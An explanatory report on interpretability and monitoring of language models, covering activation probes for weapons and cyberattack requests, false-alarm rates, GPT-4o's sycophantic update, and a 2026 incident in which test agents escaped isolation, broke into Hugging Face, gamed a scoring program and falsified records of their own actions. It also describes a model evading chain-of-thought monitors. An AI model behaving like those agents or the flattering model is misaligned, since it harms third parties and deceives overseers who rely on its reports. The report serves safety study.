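Researchers disagree about what to do with these mixed results. In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. If a probe or a well-chosen prompt works, they don't need a dictionary of features.

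The team's experience with harmful requests is a good argument for this approach. Researchers had spent years improving autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error without learning that a simpler method would do better on a practical task. The results from random networks also support it, since those networks did well on a common score without having learned anything.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on GPT-4's features, defended the more ambitious aim in reply. He argues that people who understand how a network works can tell why a fix succeeds, and so have more reason to expect it to keep working. A method tuned on known problems may fail on a new one without warning. He also thinks critics have declared the programme a failure too early. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field, each with its own assumptions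 and trade-offs.

Gao's research also changes the model instead of the tools for reading it. In November 2025, he and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so there is much less to trace. One model had learned to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found that one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. This circuit still did the task when they removed the rest of the network.

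That is close to a complete explanation of one behaviour in a language model, including the attention step that Anthropic's graphs leave out. But a model with so few connections needs far more computing power to reach the same ability as an ordinary one. The models in these experiments were also tiny by commercial standards, and closing a quotation is an unusually well-defined task. Gao and colleagues have tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one so that the first can help to explain the second. If that fails at larger sizes, their method will explain only models that are too inefficient for people to want to use.

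The choice between the two programmes depends partly on how soon developers need results. A team that must decide next month whether to release a model can use a detector that catches most harmful requests, but not a method that might explain the model in ten years. However, the detector covers only problems that people have thought of. Nanda's team accepts that limitation to get tools it can test now, while Gao regards it as the reason to keep seeking a fuller explanation of models.

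## What developers monitor in models in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic already use the kind of detectors that Nanda's team favours. They choose a few dangerous kinds of request and train a probe to recognise each one from the model's activations, rather than recording every signal. Developers also monitor text, including the conversation and, for agents, the reasoning a model writes down while it works on a task.

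### What a probe costs

The simplest kind of probe is a linear one. It multiplies each activation in a token's stream by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

flag if score > t

The x's are the activations from one layer. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b, and the developer chooses the threshold t. If the activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, the score is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this token, but 1 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but causes more false alarms.

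In the imaginary model described earlier, each token's stream has 10,000 numbers, so the probe needs 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. The forward pass uses each of the model's 120 billion weights once, which takes about 240 billion operations. The probe adds about one part in 12 million to that arithmetic. A developer could run a thousand different probes, each reading all 100 layers, and increase the total by less than 1 percent.

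### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained its detectors on artificial conversations based on written rules about what the model may discuss.

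Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to give a verdict after every token so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. This causes a problem when two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraphs and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by making some tokens count more than others in training:

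weight of token t = exp(sₜ) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens)

Here sₜ is the average score of the 16 tokens up to and including t, which stops a single odd token from triggering the alarm. If a harmful conversation has three such averages, −3, −3 and 2, the last gets about 99 percent of the weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on the probe's worst false alarm.

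The probe checks every conversation. If its score is high enough, a second classifier reads the text, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic built the second classifier from its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a live trial in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic for refusal.

The system uses 3.5 percent as much computing power as the older classifiers in the comparison. Anthropic estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its original classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model. If the older classifiers in the comparison added the same amount, the new system adds less than 1 percent.

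Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, which probably overstates the improvement. Their own table gives 0.073 percent for the older design, and two intermediate designs without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one.

Anthropic also offered rewards to people who could get past the system. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, and nobody got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The result is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that the new system is harder to defeat.

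There is better evidence that activations add something useful. On about 7,000 earlier attempts by testers, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier with a tiny fraction of the computation. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe did best when it read every layer. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

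### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one layer in the middle of the model while it processes the user's prompt. These requests are difficult to detect because a security engineer and a criminal may ask nearly the same question.

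The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, including attack requests, ordinary traffic and harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as asking how a famous data breach happened. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input. The table compares a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to judge the text.

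| Type of error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
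| Missed attacks in conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks after another model reworded them | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 score 10 and the others score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

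The selected probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. This creates the opposite risk, because a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one in a million groups of ten does so, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 percent chance of a false alarm. One design that relied on the highest individual scores flagged 82 percent of the long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

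The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models that could be used instead. When the researchers sent the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together had a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from test sets, so they may not hold for live traffic, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them.

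### A hundred thousand false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny in a test can produce an unmanageable number of alarms in a large service. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 100,000 false alarms a day. If one conversation in a million is truly harmful and the monitor catches 90 percent of those, it also raises 90 correct alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

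90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09%

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers. About one in every 1,100 conversations they read would be harmful. Running the probe would cost almost nothing compared with paying the reviewers.

A second automatic check greatly reduces the number of alarms people have to review. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the correct ones, 1,000 false alarms and 81 correct ones remain, which 12 people can review. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag the same chemistry homework, the second will clear far fewer false alarms, so Anthropic benefits from the low overlap between the probe's errors and the text classifier's.

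A company can also avoid human review by refusing every flagged request automatically. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05 percent, a service of this size would refuse 50,000 requests a day. If only 100 of the 100 million conversations were harmful, nearly everyone refused would have done nothing wrong. Losing an answer would matter little to most of them, but stopping an agent halfway through a week's work could do much more harm.

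None of these figures shows how many harmful conversations the monitor misses. Developers can measure that only on examples they already have, and the selected Gemini probe's miss rate ranged from 3 to 42 percent across the kinds of attack in the table. Suppose the monitor misses 100 harmful conversations a day, or one in a million. Reviewers would have to read about 3 million randomly chosen unflagged conversations to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. An AI reviewer could read them, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to sort through them to find the harmful conversation.

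### The update that flattered its users

A monitor also can't catch a problem it wasn't set up to detect. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

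OpenAI had tested the update, but users quickly noticed the change after the release. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company's main lesson was that it should test a model's personality as it would any safety risk. That implies OpenAI hadn't treated flattery as a reason to hold back a release.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's flattery, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may like being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, but regret it a month later. The explanation describes how OpenAI trained the model and doesn't identify any neurons or features that produced the flattery. It was still enough to act on, since OpenAI could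 restore the earlier version and change its training methods.

OpenAI could have read every activation in the updated model before releasing it. A probe for flattery might have caught the problem, but a person checking a few hundred answers for flattery might have caught it too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some of them escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

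OpenAI had seen warning signs. Its technical report on the incident says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised against stopping the test because they saw no need. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI took it offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

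OpenAI's monitoring had detected part of the problem two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant it was. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in public products so the tests would show what the models could do. It argues that those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe.

#### The records

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a research group that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources: a store of more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning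 from one agent's run.

Both sources are text, not activations, and the text alone was too much for three people to read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, at an estimated cost of $400,000.

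Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that they often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It didn't see any of them lie but couldn't rule out that some had.

METR estimates that its transcripts missed a little under 10 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

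#### The motives

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, and OpenAI's report gives a similar reason. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had already concluded this in their written reasoning. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

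METR's account is probably more reliable on this point, because METR compared the agents' reasoning with their messages and actions. But it relies largely on what the agents wrote, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. For instance, when Claude explained how it had added two numbers, it described the school method, though it had used a different one. Researchers could test a stated reason by rerunning the model with that part of the reasoning or the related activations changed, to see whether it still joined the attack. METR couldn't do this with the unreleased research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

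METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. As with GPT-4o, the company attributed the behaviour at least partly to how it had trained the model.

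### Written reasoning became harder to monitor

After the attack, OpenAI began to monitor its agents' tools, actions and written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, more closely, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The chain of thought is convenient to monitor because people and other language models can read it without a probe or a dictionary of features. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

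OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after OpenAI and METR published their reports. In the model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI warned of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the documentation defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tested monitorability in ordinary conditions and in conditions that encouraged the model to avoid detection.

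OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors in the second kind of test, where researchers had usually told the model to try. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

That last result is reassuring, since a monitor has less to catch when a model rarely misbehaves. But if evaluators rely partly on written reasoning to notice misbehaviour, they may miss more of it in a model whose reasoning reveals less.

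Some safety researchers were more worried about Astra's design, which uses looped transformers. An ordinary transformer runs each token through its layers once, while a looped one repeats some of the layers, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

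Developers could still record every activation from the extra loops, but they would lose some of the text that now helps them find problems they didn't expect. Someone reading an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating may come across a plan to break into another company, even if nobody had thought to look for one. A probe trained to detect cheating would give only a score for cheating. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, might recover some of the lost information if their descriptions are accurate.
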